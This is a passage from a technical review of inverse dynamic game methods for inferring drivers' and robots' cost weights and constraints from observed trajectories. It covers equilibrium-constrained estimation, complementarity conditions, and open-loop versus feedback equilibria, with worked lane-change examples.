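4. Give all the unknowns and equations to a general nonlinear solver. Peters and colleagues use IPOPT, an open-source program that improves the trajectory, costates and weights together.
5. Repeat from other starting points, and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. Then run the curvature test on each player's cost there.

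The third step has to be done separately for each player, because each player's weights have their own scale. In their linear-quadratic example, Peters and colleagues print a constraint that makes all the players' weights sum to 1 in total, which fixes only one overall scale. Making each player's weights sum to 1 fixes every player's scale.

The method needs smooth costs because of the fourth step. The constraints already contain first derivatives of the costs and dynamics, so a solver that uses the constraints' gradients needs second derivatives. The solver also assigns a multiplier to each equation in G. These multipliers are separate from the players' costates, which the solver treats as ordinary unknowns.

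### What the simulations found

The collision-avoidance game in which Peters and colleagues tested the residual method was part of a comparison between the two methods. In it, two vehicles had to swap sides of an area about two metres across. Each vehicle's state consisted of its position, heading and speed, and it controlled its turning rate and acceleration. Its cost had five features:

- distance from its goal near the end of the game
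- closeness to the other vehicle
- speed
- turning rate
- acceleration

The researchers chose weights for both vehicles, computed an open-loop equilibrium and added Gaussian noise to it. They generated 40 random records at each of 22 noise levels, for a total of 880, and each estimate used one 25-second record. The estimator received noisy readings of the whole state in one version and of everything except the speeds in the other. It never observed the vehicles' actions.

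They scored the estimates in two ways. One score was the average distance between the vehicles' true positions and those in the game solved with the estimated weights. The other was the *cosine error*,

1 − (1/N) Σᵢ θᵢᵀθ̂ᵢ / (‖θᵢ‖ ‖θ̂ᵢ‖),

where N is the number of players, θᵢ is player i's true weight vector and θ̂ᵢ is the estimate. It depends only on the direction of each vector, so the arbitrary scale of a player's weights doesn't matter. An error of 0 means that every direction is correct. In the misread lane change, with the weight on effort included, it is about 0.004 for the residual method and 0.001 for the equilibrium-constrained method.

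Without noise, the equilibrium-constrained method was as reliable as the residual method. As the noise increased, it was more accurate and its estimates varied less. The difference is clearest in the number of unusable games, meaning those too badly conditioned to solve:

| Observations | Unusable games, residual method | Unusable games, equilibrium-constrained method |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 104 of 880 (12%) | 0 of 880 |
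| No speeds | 218 of 880 (25%) | 0 of 880 |

The equilibrium-constrained method is less prone to such failures because, unlike the residual method, it must find both the costs and a trajectory that satisfies the equations.

A larger test had five cars on a highway, each with its own preferred lane and speed. According to the plots in Peters's dissertation, the position noise ranged up to about 0.22 metres, compared with about 0.14 in the two-vehicle test. The equilibrium-constrained method again estimated both the weights and the trajectories more accurately, and leaving out the speeds made little difference to it. For the residual method, leaving out the speeds hardly changed the error in the weights but clearly increased the error in the trajectories. Peters and colleagues explain that some weights affect the trajectory much more than others. Fitting the trajectory accounts for this, unlike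 minimising the residual.

The comparison was fair in one important respect, because the researchers gave the residual method the same smoothed trajectory they used to start their own. The difference in accuracy therefore comes from enforcing the equilibrium conditions during the fit, as in the lane-change table.

But the simulations could not show what happens when the model is wrong, because the data came from the same model that the estimator assumed, with the right players, features, dynamics, time horizon, equilibrium concept and type of noise. Real drivers would violate several of these assumptions at once. Because the method enforces the equilibrium conditions exactly, it treats every departure from them as measurement error. If driver 1 misjudges the gap and opens it too little, the method will either distort the weights or attribute the driver's mistake to the sensor.

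Some mistakes can be modeled as noise. Menner and Zeilinger allow for a person who misjudges the starting state or carries out a good plan imprecisely. In a game, such a mistake would shift every later state, which would violate the assumption in simple least squares that the errors in the states are independent.

The method is also slower than the residual method, although the two-vehicle estimates took less than a second in timing tests on a laptop. The same equations can continue past the last observation, so the method can use observations of the start of an interaction to estimate costs and predict the rest.

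### Treating the game solver as a black box

Another option is the nested approach, which searches over the weights using an existing game solver as a black box. It is easy to program, requires no derivatives, and works with any solver, including one that handles collision limits, but it has to solve a whole game for every guess of the weights.

The number of guesses can grow quickly with the number of unknown weights. The lane change has two unknown weights and an explicit formula for the equilibrium, so a computer can try thousands of pairs almost instantly. In the two-vehicle simulation, each vehicle has five weights, or four ratios once the scale is fixed. Trying only ten values for each of the eight ratios across both vehicles would mean solving 100 million games.

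*LUCIDGames* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2020) reduces this number with an unscented Kalman filter, which tests a small, carefully chosen set of guesses around the current estimate. The filter solves one game per guess and shifts the estimate towards the guesses that best predicted the next observation. It ran 40 times a second in a three-player driving game. But each prediction starts from the previously observed state, so the filter needs good readings of the whole state. The equilibrium-constrained method can work without some of those readings. It also avoids solving a separate game for each guess, because it estimates the weights and the equilibrium together.

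Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora (2022), in *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives*, keep the game solver but calculate how its solution responds to the parameters. Let z stand for all the states, actions and multipliers. Without inequality constraints, differentiating G(z; θ) = 0 gives

∂z/∂θ = −(∂G/∂z)⁻¹ ∂G/∂θ,

provided the inverse exists. In the lane change, raising either true weight by 0.1 lowers the final shortfall by about 5 centimetres. An analyst whose fitted shortfall is too high therefore knows which way to move the weights without trying other guesses. In simulations of three, five and seven cars merging onto a road, this method needed an average of 11, 19 and 23 updates.

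Liu and colleagues also ran the equilibrium-constrained method on these merges, with each car's preferred speed and lane as the unknown parameters. With three cars, the parameter error was 2.39 for the equilibrium-constrained method and 0.41 for theirs, but the trajectory errors were almost equal, at 1.32 and 1.29 metres. Their method took 0.081 seconds, against 0.060 for the equilibrium-constrained method. The equilibrium-constrained version left out inequality constraints that the simulated cars had to obey, so the gap in parameter error doesn't show that differentiating through a solver is better in itself. The results do show that two estimates can predict the cars' paths about equally well even when one is much less accurate about what the drivers want.

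## Handling collision limits and other inequality constraints

The simulated cars in the merging experiment obeyed limits that the equilibrium-constrained method left out. Real drivers face such limits too, because a car can accelerate only so fast and two cars can't occupy the same space. An analyst who omits a limit that affected the observed driving will mistake its effects for the drivers' preferences.

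### Slack or a multiplier, but not both

Suppose driver 1's car is too weak to open more than 3.8 metres in the first interval, or 0.2 metres per metre of initial shortfall. The limit gets a multiplier κ, the rate at which driver 1's cost would fall if the limit were relaxed. The condition for the first move becomes

a₀ = λ₁ − κ,

and the limit itself adds

3.8 − a₀ ≥ 0, κ ≥ 0, (3.8 − a₀)κ = 0.

The difference 3.8 − a₀ is the *slack*. The last equation is the *complementarity* condition, which prevents the slack and the multiplier κ from both being positive. If driver 1 would stop short of 3.8 metres, a higher limit wouldn't help and κ is zero. If κ is positive, driver 1 must be at the limit, and the limit *binds*. The slack and κ are both zero only in a borderline case, such as a limit of exactly 5 metres.

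The second interval works as before, so x₁ = 4x₂. The first interval now gives x₁ = 19 − 3.8 − 2(x₁ + x₂), and therefore x₂ = 15.2/14.

| | Shortfall (m) | Driver 1 opens (m) | Driver 2 opens (m) | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 19, 4, 1 | 5, then 1 | 10, then 2 | 0 |
| Limit of 3.8 m | 19, 4.34, 1.09 | 3.8, then 1.09 | 10.86, then 2.17 | 1.63 |

(From a shortfall of 1 metre, the later shortfalls would be 0.229 and 0.057, and κ would be 0.086.)

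### Preferences behind a binding limit

An analyst who doesn't know about the limit would write driver 1's equations as

3.8 = 5.43θ₁ and 1.09 = 1.09θ₁.

The first gives a weight of 0.70 and the second gives 1. Least squares returns 0.71, even though every reading is exact. The equilibrium-constrained method does no better, estimating 0.71 and 1.99 for the two drivers. If driver 1 then bought a stronger car, the analyst would predict a first move of about 3.9 metres instead of 5.

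With the multiplier included, the first equation becomes 3.8 = 5.43θ₁ − κ. Since κ can be any non-negative number, this equation shows only that θ₁ is at least 0.7. The second move was below the limit, so its equation still gives θ₁ = 1, which makes κ = 1.63. If the second move had also been at a limit, the record would have given only lower bounds on the weight, because a player at a limit takes the same action whether it wanted to go slightly further or much further.

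Leaving out the moments when a control is at its limit, an option Molloy and colleagues describe, would also give the right answer here. It wouldn't work for a limit on the distance between cars, because that limit's multiplier enters the costate recursion and so affects every earlier move.

When the record is exact, the analyst can see which limits bind. The multiplier is zero wherever a limit has slack and non-negative elsewhere, so the residual method remains a convex least-squares problem. Noise makes this rule unreliable. If the analyst read the first move as 3.75 metres, the limit would appear to have 5 centimetres of slack, and setting κ to zero would then lower the estimate of θ₁ from 1 to 0.70.

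### Limits that several players share

The power of driver 1's car restricts only driver 1, but a collision limit depends on both drivers. Suppose the shortfall after the first interval must not exceed 3.2 metres. The first moves must then add up to at least 15.8 metres, so the less driver 2 opens, the more driver 1 must open at a minimum.

The solution concept for such games is the *generalized Nash equilibrium*. Pustilnik and Borrelli (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Games for Cooperative Iterative Tasks*, define it as a joint strategy in which no player can lower its cost by making a feasible change to its own strategy. Each player's feasible strategies depend on what the others do.

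In the lane change with this collision limit, the shortfalls are 3.2 and 0.8 metres. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the drivers' multipliers for the limit. The first moves are

a₀ = 4 + σ₁ and b₀ = 8 + σ₂, with σ₁ + σ₂ = 3.8.

Every non-negative split of the 3.8 gives a different equilibrium:

| σ₁ and σ₂ | Driver 1's first move (m) | Driver 2's first move (m) | J₁ | J₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3.8 | 4 | 11.8 | 13.8 | 81.8 |
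| 1.9 and 1.9 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 23.2 | 61.2 |
| 3.8 and 0 | 7.8 | 8 | 36.2 | 44.2 |

In the top row, driver 2 would like to open less but can't without breaking the limit, because driver 1's plan is fixed.

Solvers usually pick one equilibrium by giving all players the same multiplier for a shared limit. Liu and colleagues do this to represent equal responsibility for avoiding a collision. Zhang and Tsiotras note that the resulting *variational* equilibria are only some of the generalized equilibria, but use them because the multipliers would otherwise not be unique. Pustilnik and Borrelli instead scale a common multiplier by a separate factor for each player and vary these factors to explore different equilibria.

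Equal multipliers mean equal responsibility only relative to the scale of each player's cost. Multiplying driver 2's whole cost by 10 doesn't change the equilibrium when there are no shared limits, but with a shared multiplier it changes the first moves from 5.9 and 9.9 metres to about 7.5 and 8.3. Fixing each driver's weight on effort at 1 is therefore an assumption that can affect the equilibrium.

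How the analyst treats the shared limit also affects the estimates. If the drivers play the middle row and the analyst ignores the limit, the residual method returns weights of 1.46 and 2.46. These overstate how much both drivers mind a tight gap, whereas the limit on driver 1's car had the opposite effect. If the drivers play the top row and the analyst assumes a common multiplier, the estimates are 0.54 and 2.46. Separate multipliers recover the true weights of 1 and 2 in both cases, because the second moves determine the weights. However, separate multipliers add unknowns, and a short record may not determine them all.

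### Why standard solvers struggle

The equilibrium-constrained method gives the KKT conditions to a general solver as constraints. Complementarity requires each inequality's slack and multiplier to be nonnegative, with at least one of them zero. Averaging a permitted pair that has positive slack with one that has a positive multiplier makes both quantities positive, which violates the condition. The problem is therefore nonconvex even without products of weights and unknown states.

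Many solvers repeatedly replace the constraints with linear approximations, but at the corner the linear approximation of (3.8 − a₀)κ = 0 is 0 = 0, which doesn't restrict a₀ or κ. Interior-point solvers such as IPOPT have another difficulty. They keep the slack 3.8 − a₀ and the multiplier κ strictly positive while they search, so the product of the two can't be zero.

Trying every combination of binding and non-binding limits is possible only in small games. Seven cars form 21 pairs, so over ten time steps they have 210 collision limits and about 10⁶³ combinations. For linear-quadratic games, Bemporad formulates the choice of which limits bind as a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Specialised solvers can then rule out many combinations without trying each one.

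A common remedy is to require the product of slack and multiplier to equal a small positive number ρ, which the solver gradually reduces. In the lane change with the 3.8-metre limit, driver 1's first move is 3.35 metres when ρ is 1, 3.74 when it is 0.1 and 3.79 when it is 0.01. Zhang and Tsiotras use this relaxation because exact complementarity can make the equations in each Newton step nearly singular.

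### Differentiating through the game solver

Liu and colleagues keep the complementarity conditions inside the forward game, where specialised solvers can handle them. The outer search adjusts only the cost parameters and the starting state, which it must estimate because the observations are noisy.

They write the forward game as a *mixed complementarity problem*. The unknown vector z contains the states, actions, costates and multipliers, and each entry zⱼ has a lower bound ℓⱼ, an upper bound uⱼ and a matching function Fⱼ. A solution satisfies one of three conditions for each entry:

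- zⱼ is strictly between its bounds and Fⱼ(z) = 0.
- zⱼ = ℓⱼ and Fⱼ(z) ≥ 0.
- zⱼ = uⱼ and Fⱼ(z) ≤ 0.

Each inequality constraint's multiplier has a lower bound of zero and is paired with that constraint's slack. The other variables have no bounds, so the functions paired with them, which come from the stationarity conditions and the dynamics, must equal zero.

The next step is to find how the solution responds to the weights. If an entry is at its bound and its function is not zero, a small change in the weights leaves it there, so its derivative is zero. For the remaining entries z̄ and their functions F̄, the implicit function theorem gives

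∂z̄/∂θ = −(∂F̄/∂z̄)⁻¹ ∂F̄/∂θ.

This is the earlier formula, restricted to the entries that can change. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the negative log-likelihood, and gradient descent updates the parameters.

In the lane change with the 3.8-metre limit, raising θ₁ from 1 to 1.1 leaves driver 1's first move unchanged, increases the second by about 8 centimetres and reduces the final shortfall by about 2 centimetres. If the analyst starts from the mistaken weight of 0.71 but now includes the limit, driver 1 opens 0.82 metres in the second interval of the solved game, compared with 1.09 in the record, so a gradient step would raise the weight.

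But the gradient can't recover a preference when the limit makes all its plausible values predict the same observations. If the analyst knew driver 2's weight and had recorded only driver 1's first move, every θ₁ above about 0.70 would predict 3.8 metres. The derivative would be zero throughout that range, so the search would stop at the first value it reached there.

The derivative doesn't exist when a constraint's slack and multiplier are both zero. With a limit of exactly 5 metres, lowering θ₁ by 0.1 reduces the first move by 0.37 metres, but raising it has no effect. Liu and colleagues use a one-sided derivative in such cases and replace the inverse with a least-squares solution when the matrix can't be inverted. Neither problem arose in 100 simulations of a two-player game.

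Computing the derivative takes little extra computation. The open-source solver presented in *MixedComplementarityProblems.jl* (Fridovich-Keil, 2026) does it by reusing a matrix factorisation from its last Newton step. In 20 lane-change games, its derivatives differed from numerical approximations by at most 0.1%. The solver can also process many versions of a game at once, about 100 times faster than separate calls to PATH, the most widely used solver for these problems. This would help an analyst try many starting guesses.

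### Collisions in the merging experiment

In the merging simulations, one car joined a busy road without knowing the other cars' preferred speeds and lanes. It kept the last ten observations of their positions and orientations, taken a tenth of a second apart. At each step it updated its estimates of those preferences, solved a game and carried out the first action of its plan. The limits covered speed, acceleration, steering, lane boundaries, a traffic light and collisions.

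Liu and colleagues compared four ways of planning, with 100 trials for each number of cars:

| How the merging car treats the others | Collisions with 3 cars | Collisions with 5 cars | Collisions with 7 cars | Parameter error with 7 cars | Trajectory error with 7 cars (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates preferences by differentiating through the solver | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.46 | 1.89 |
| Estimates preferences with the equilibrium-constrained method | 0 | 1 | 7 | 1.93 | 2.01 |
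| Takes their initial speeds and lanes as their preferences | 0 | 5 | 8 | 2.44 | 8.18 |
| Assumes they keep a constant velocity | 28 | 44 | 43 | none | 3.07 |

The equilibrium-constrained method ignored the limits only during estimation, when it replaced the collision limit with a soft penalty for closeness. The car then planned with all the limits enforced, so the extra collisions reflect worse estimates. In the seven-car case, the planner also failed to find a feasible solution 22 times using these estimates, compared with once using the differentiable solver's.

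Liu and colleagues describe the safety improvement as statistically significant. The seven-car collision counts alone are weaker evidence, since an exact test of one collision against seven gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.065. The two methods differ much more clearly in parameter error, but that difference had little effect on the merging car's own cost. For both methods, this cost was not significantly higher than in a game solved with the true preferences.

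Constant-velocity forecasts predicted paths better than the fixed guesses about preferences did, but they led to far more collisions. This is consistent with Peters's criticism of forecasting first and planning afterwards.

With seven cars, each estimate and plan took 0.68 seconds on average, too long for real-time use at ten decisions a second. A smaller test on real robots was fast enough, averaging 0.035 seconds per computation. In that test, a wheeled robot followed another robot, and then a person, while estimating where its target was heading.

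A solution of the complementarity problem must still pass the curvature test, but only in the directions that the limits allow. For players who make discrete choices, *Computing normalized Nash equilibria for generalized Nash games with nonconvex players* (2025) shows that solving the KKT conditions with common multipliers may not produce an equilibrium.

### Separating costs from multipliers

*Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*, by Ren and Kamgarpour, covers linear-quadratic games with Gaussian disturbances. It assumes that the analyst knows the players' equilibrium policies and shared limits, that these limits are linear in the expected states, and that all players have the same multiplier for them.

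A linear limit adds only a linear term to each player's Lagrangian. The constrained equilibrium is therefore also the equilibrium of a game without limits, in which player i has the linear cost

l̄ᵢ = lᵢ + cλ.

Here lᵢ is the player's own linear cost, c holds the coefficients of the limits and λ holds their multipliers. The procedure has three steps:

1. Working backwards from the end of the game, solve a quadratic program at each time for the quadratic costs and the combined linear term l̄ᵢ.
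2. Write the expected value of each limit as a linear function of the multipliers, and find multipliers that satisfy complementarity.
3. Subtract cλ from l̄ᵢ to obtain lᵢ.

The term lᵢ describes where a car is trying to go. Ren and Kamgarpour suggest that keeping it separate from the collision limits can help show whether a sharp turn came from the car's own goal or from one of those limits.

One equilibrium, however, isn't enough to settle that question without further assumptions. In the lane change with equal multipliers of 1.9, the drivers would make exactly the same moves with multipliers of zero if each driver's own cost included an extra 1.9x₁. Any mixture of the two explanations would also fit. A record in which the limit doesn't bind would distinguish between these explanations. From a shortfall of 9.5 metres, the original drivers would open 2.5 and 5 metres in the first interval,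 while drivers with the extra cost would open 3.4 and 4.9.

The second step selects one explanation. Its printed formula calculates the expected states from the starting state and the multipliers, but omits the players' own linear costs. This is correct when those costs are zero, as in the paper's test games, where every player is trying to reach the origin, but it would be wrong for cars with different destinations.

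The test used 100 random games with three players, 20 time steps and minimum distances between neighbouring players. The estimated costs and multipliers closely reproduced the policies and paths. This supports the first step, but the policies depend only on the sum l̄ᵢ, so reproducing them can't show whether the procedure divided the sum correctly. The paper says that neither the costs nor the multipliers have to be unique. Its bound on how well costs transfer to new dynamics applies only to games without limits.

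### Learning the limits themselves

The analyst may know the agents' costs but not the limits. *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (Zhang, Chiu and Chou, 2025) addresses this case by inferring the limits from recorded equilibria.

Suppose the analyst knows that θ₁ is 1 and wants to find the largest first move, c, that driver 1's car allows. If driver 1's first move was 3.8 metres, the stationarity condition gives a multiplier of κ = 5.43 − 3.8 = 1.63. Because κ is positive, the limit was binding, so c is 3.8. If driver 1's first move was 5 metres, as in the original game, κ is zero, and the analyst learns only that c is at least 5. The analyst can therefore locate a limit exactly when it binds, although the move then doesn't reveal how strong the driver's preference is.

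To search over many possible limits, Zhang and colleagues turn complementarity into a mixed-integer program. For this limit, a standard way to do so is

0 ≤ c − a₀ ≤ Mz, 0 ≤ κ ≤ M(1 − z), z = 0 or 1,

where M is larger than any plausible slack or multiplier. If z is 0 there can be no slack, and if z is 1 the multiplier must be zero.

Several limits may fit the demonstrations. If the demonstrations are equilibria, the true limit is one of these. Zhang and colleagues use this fact to prove that a path is safe if it satisfies every limit that fits and unsafe if it violates every one. A robot can therefore plan within the part of the space known to be safe, even when the exact limit is uncertain.

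In simulations and experiments with ground robots, the method recovered limits on collisions, proximity and lines of sight. A single-agent method could not find limits that fully explained the interactions. Another method represented limits as steep costs, but its results could not be used to plan safely.

Knowing the costs is a strong assumption, but an analyst can sometimes infer both the costs and the limits. In the lane change, driver 1's second move fixes θ₁ at 1, and the analyst can then infer the limit from the first move. Comparing people can also help, because they may share a limit but have different preferences. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) groups demonstrations by preference while estimating the limits they share, though it doesn't model the demonstrators as players in a game.

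Robots could also learn one another's limits while moving. In *Inverse Safety Filtering*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) study robots whose intended actions pass through a safety filter, which adjusts actions that would break a limit. An observer infers the limit from the filtered actions. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the estimates converge and test the method on four-legged robots.

Most of these methods need a model of the dynamics. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) learn the dynamics of a single agent from safe demonstrations, then simulate nearby behaviour that would have achieved a higher reward. If an expert passed up such an improvement, a limit may have ruled it out. In five simulated control tasks, the learned limits reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with an earlier method.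 The inference depends on knowing the reward, because an expert with a different goal would also pass up those improvements.

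## Estimating costs when agents react to each other's moves

An exact record with no binding limits can still give the wrong weights if the drivers react to each other and the analyst assumes that they don't. Suppose the drivers in the lane change play the feedback equilibrium. The shortfall goes from 19 to 4.22 to 1.06 metres, driver 1 opens 4.75 and then 1.06, and driver 2 opens 10.03 and then 2.11. The open-loop equations for driver 1 are

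4.75 = 5.28θ₁ and 1.06 = 1.06θ₁.

The first gives weights of 0.90 for driver 1 and 1.90 for driver 2, and the second gives 1 and 2. Least squares returns about 0.90 and 1.90, and the equilibrium-constrained method does slightly worse, at 0.895 and 1.885. More records wouldn't help, because the error comes from the model rather than the measurements.

The analyst mistakes each driver's reliance on the other for a weaker dislike of tight gaps.

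### Adding the reaction term

To correct the estimates, the analyst has to include the reaction term, which requires the slope of the other driver's policy. In this game the policies are proportional to the shortfall, so the analyst can read the slopes off the record. They are 2.11/4.22 = ½ for driver 2 and 1.06/4.22 = ¼ for driver 1. The equations for the first moves become

4.75 = θ₁(4.22 + ½ · 1.06) and 10.03 = θ₂(4.22 + ¾ · 1.06),

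which give weights of 1 and 2. The second moves give the same weights, so all four equations now agree.

The opposite mistake causes an error of similar size. If the drivers play the open-loop equilibrium but the analyst uses the feedback equations, the estimates are 1.11 and 2.10.

### Which equilibrium to assume

A feedback equilibrium assumes more about the players than an open-loop one. *First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Nonlinear Dynamic Games* (2020) points out that they must be able to measure the state at every step. Each player must also know how the others would respond in every state, which is a strong assumption for drivers who don't know each other. The open-loop model suits drivers who can't see each other, and it is also reasonable for a manoeuvre that ends before anyone can respond.

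The choice between open-loop and closed-loop equilibria matters less when many players are only weakly connected. *Quantitative comparison of closed- and open-loop linear-quadratic $N$-player differential games* studies N players who each control their own state and interact only through their costs. Let ε measure how far these costs are from costs with no cross terms between players. Under the paper's conditions, the mean-square gap between the two equilibria is at most proportional to N³ε². If ε shrinks like 1/N², this bound shrinks like 1/N. That is a demanding condition, because if each player cares about its distance from the average of all the players, ε shrinks only like 1/√N and the bound grows with N.

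The data can sometimes help the analyst choose between the open-loop and feedback models, but a good fit is weak evidence that a model is right. With the wrong weights of 0.895 and 1.885, the open-loop model reproduces every number in the feedback record to within 6 centimetres. If the analyst lets driver 1 weigh the two intervals differently, the open-loop model fits driver 1's moves exactly, with weights of 0.875 on the first shortfall and 1 on the second, and it would do so from any starting shortfall.

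An unexpected disturbance is more informative, because drivers committed to a plan won't adjust to it. But drivers who repeatedly solve open-loop games will adjust, and in the last interval they make the same moves as feedback drivers. A response to a disturbance therefore shows that the drivers are watching the gap, but not that they anticipate each other's reactions.

Replacing driver 2 can distinguish between these explanations. If the new driver is indifferent to the gap, driver 1 has no reaction to anticipate. The original driver 1 would then open 11.4 metres in the first interval, while the open-loop driver with weights of 0.875 and 1 would open 11 metres.

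The clearest sign of feedback play is a costly action that benefits a player only through someone else's response, such as player 1's movement in the pursuit game of Li and colleagues. In another of their examples, two players try to catch each other, but player 1 aims at twice player 2's true position. Unlike the open-loop trajectory, the feedback trajectory is robust to this error.

### Why nonlinear games are harder

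In the lane change, the analyst could find the slope of driver 2's policy from a single record. The analyst can't do this in a nonlinear game, because the record shows only what driver 2 did in one state at each time, not what driver 2 would have done in a slightly different state.

To compute the slope from the model, the analyst must solve the later stages of the game, and the solution depends on every player's unknown weights. The equations are therefore no longer linear in the weights, and the players' problems can no longer be solved separately. For this reason, Li and colleagues expect numerical difficulties if the residual method is extended to nonlinear feedback games.

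There are two main ways around this. The analyst can guess the weights, compute the policies they imply and improve the guess. Or, given enough records, the analyst can estimate the policies directly and then look for costs that explain them.

### Searching with approximate games

Li and colleagues take the first approach, searching for the weights and initial state whose feedback equilibrium comes closest to the observations. These observations may be noisy, omit some state variables and have gaps in time. If the noise is Gaussian, this is again a least-squares fit, but only over the observed steps.

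Each round of the search has five steps:

1. Solve the game approximately for the current weights and initial state. An existing solver, ILQGames, replaces the dynamics with a linear approximation and the costs with a quadratic one around the current trajectory. It solves the resulting linear-quadratic game, uses the policies to update the trajectory, and repeats until the trajectory settles.
2. Hold that linear-quadratic game fixed, and calculate how its trajectory would change with the initial state.
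3. Move the initial state in the direction that reduces the error, with a step size chosen to make sure the error falls.
4. Solve the game again from the new initial state.
5. Calculate how the trajectory changes with the weights, and update them in the same way.

The search stops when the weights barely change. If it runs out of rounds first, it returns the best solution found so far.

The lane change is already linear-quadratic, so neither the game nor the gradient needs approximating. Suppose the search starts from weights of 0.9 and 1.9. With these weights, the feedback game leaves a shortfall of 4.42 metres after the first interval, compared with 4.22 in the record, and driver 1 opens 4.50 metres instead of 4.75. Raising θ₁ reduces both errors.

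In a nonlinear game, the gradient is approximate because changing the weights changes the trajectory, which in turn changes the linear-quadratic game that steps 2 and 5 hold fixed. Li and colleagues ignore this effect. In their tests, the approximate gradient almost always gave a descent direction, and the error fell steadily on average. But the problem is nonconvex, and different sets of weights can produce the same feedback trajectories, so the search may not end at the true weights even if the error falls steadily.

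### Following a leader

Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated pair of vehicles, in which a leader tries to guide a follower into a particular lane. The game has 40 steps, and the vehicles have the same states and controls as in the collision-avoidance simulation. There are four unknown weights:

| Vehicle | Feature | True weight |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Its own sideways distance from position zero | 0 |
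| Leader | The follower's distance from the target lane | 8 |
| Follower | Its sideways distance from the leader | 4 |
| Follower | Difference between its speed and a speed of 1 | 4 |

In the harder version, the estimator never received speeds, and it received no data from steps 11 to 19. In the easier one, it received the whole state at every step. The researchers added noise at ten levels and generated ten records at each. They compared their algorithm with the equilibrium-constrained method, which assumes open-loop play.

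In both versions, the costs estimated by the feedback algorithm reproduced the true trajectory more accurately and gave better predictions from starting positions that were not in the data.

The open-loop method probably struggled because of the test's design. The leader starts at position zero, which is also the target lane, and is heading straight along the road. As in the pursuit game, an open-loop leader starting this way would gain nothing by moving sideways, whatever non-negative weights it had on its two features, so the open-loop model can't explain why the leader steers at all. The experiment is good evidence that the equilibrium concept can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show how much it matters in ordinary traffic, where drivers also have their own reasons to steer.

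The scoring also favoured the feedback algorithm. Li and colleagues put the estimated costs from both methods into a feedback game and compared the resulting trajectories. This is a sensible test of the costs, but the open-loop method might have predicted better with the open-loop game it was designed for. They didn't report errors in the estimated weights.

A second experiment added a third vehicle, which the follower had to avoid while staying close to the leader. This game had 30 steps, twelve state variables and five unknown weights. The follower's cost included the negative logarithm of its squared distance to the third vehicle. This term made the cost nonconvex and caused numerical problems for the open-loop method, so the researchers added a small penalty on the squared weights. The feedback algorithm again did better with both complete and incomplete records.

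Li and colleagues' algorithm estimated the weights on quadratic features in a game with a nonconvex cost. They conclude that it can infer nonconvex costs, but they fixed the coefficient on the logarithmic term at its true value, so the experiment didn't test whether the algorithm could learn how strongly the follower wanted to avoid the third vehicle.

### Estimating the policies first

The second approach avoids solving the game during estimation. It uses the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman* (HJB) equations, which describe a feedback equilibrium through each player's *value function* Vᵢ(x), the cost player i will incur from state x onwards. The derivative of the value function serves as the costate, but is defined in every state, not only along the recorded path.

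Let the dynamics be dx/dt = f(x) + Σⱼ Gⱼ(x)uⱼ, and let πⱼ be player j's policy. If player i's cost is the integral over an unlimited time of a state cost Qᵢ(x) and quadratic action costs with matrices Rᵢⱼ, the equations are

0 = Qᵢ + Σⱼ πⱼᵀRᵢⱼπⱼ + (∂Vᵢ/∂x)(f + Σⱼ Gⱼπⱼ),

πᵢ = −½ Rᵢᵢ⁻¹ Gᵢᵀ (∂Vᵢ/∂x)ᵀ.

The first equation requires the current cost to equal the rate at which the remaining cost falls. The second gives player i's best action. As in linear-quadratic games, when the policies are known, the players' equations separate and become linear in the unknown weights, which here include the weights of the value functions.

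*Offline and Online Nonlinear Inverse Differential Games* estimates the agents' costs in two stages. The analyst first writes each value function as a weighted sum of chosen features and fits the resulting policies to the recorded states and actions by least squares. The analyst then substitutes the fitted policies into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equations, evaluates the equations at a grid of states, and solves for the cost weights. The grid can include states the agents never visited, because the equations must hold at every state.

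The lane change with no final time, in which both drivers open the gap at a rate equal to the shortfall x, shows both stages. If V₁ = Px², the best action is a = Px. Driver 1's recorded action is a = x, so P = 1. The HJB equation is then

θx² + x² + rx² − 4x² = 0,

where θ is the weight on the gap and r is the weight on driver 2's effort. This gives θ + r = 3, the same set of costs as before.

The method returns the whole set of equivalent costs. In the paper's numerical example, the state has two variables, y and z, and player 1's true weights on y², yz and z² are 2, 0 and 2. One estimate was 1.004, 0.498 and 2, yet it reproduced the trajectories almost perfectly. This is because dy/dt = −2y + z, which makes 4y² − 2yz the rate at which y² falls. Provided that y settles at zero, the total of this expression over the whole game is the starting value of y², whatever the players do. Adding any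 multiple of it to the cost therefore leaves behaviour the same, so the two sets of weights cannot be distinguished with any amount of data from this system.

### Features that fit together

The features for the costs and value functions can't be chosen independently. The paper tested what happens when either set is wrong:

| Error in the assumed features | Estimated weights on y², yz and z² | Error in the states |
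|---|---|---|
| None | 1.004, 0.498, 2 | 0.010 |
| Value function lacks a term ½ sin(z²) | 1.004, 0.498, 2.000 | 453 |
| State cost is off by y⁴/5 | −3.57, −5.51, 3.30 | 1,811 |

The last column adds up the normalised errors over the whole record, so only the relative sizes matter. When the value function lacks a term, the first stage finds a policy that is wrong by a limited amount. If the cost features can explain that policy, the second stage adds no further error. When the cost features are wrong, the first stage still finds the right policy, but no weights satisfy the HJB equation in every state. The least-squares weights violate the equation as little as possible, but the error in the behaviour they predict has no general bound. In this example, the predicted trajectories didn't follow the trends of the real ones.

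The test was harsh because the recorded runs started with y between −3 and 3, while the grid extended to 10 in each direction. At y = ±10, the erroneous term y⁴/5 is 2,000, ten times the true cost 2y². A grid closer to the data would have reduced the mismatch but been less informative about behaviour elsewhere.

The paper's remedy is to choose the cost features after fitting the policies. The analyst substitutes the fitted value functions and policies into the HJB equations and finds the terms needed to balance them. In the lane change, for example, a value function with an x⁴ term leads to a policy with an x³ term, so squared effort contains x⁶. The state cost then needs x⁴ and x⁶ terms as well as x². Adding these terms makes the equations solvable, but it is not evidence that the driver's actual preferences depend on the sixth power of the gap.

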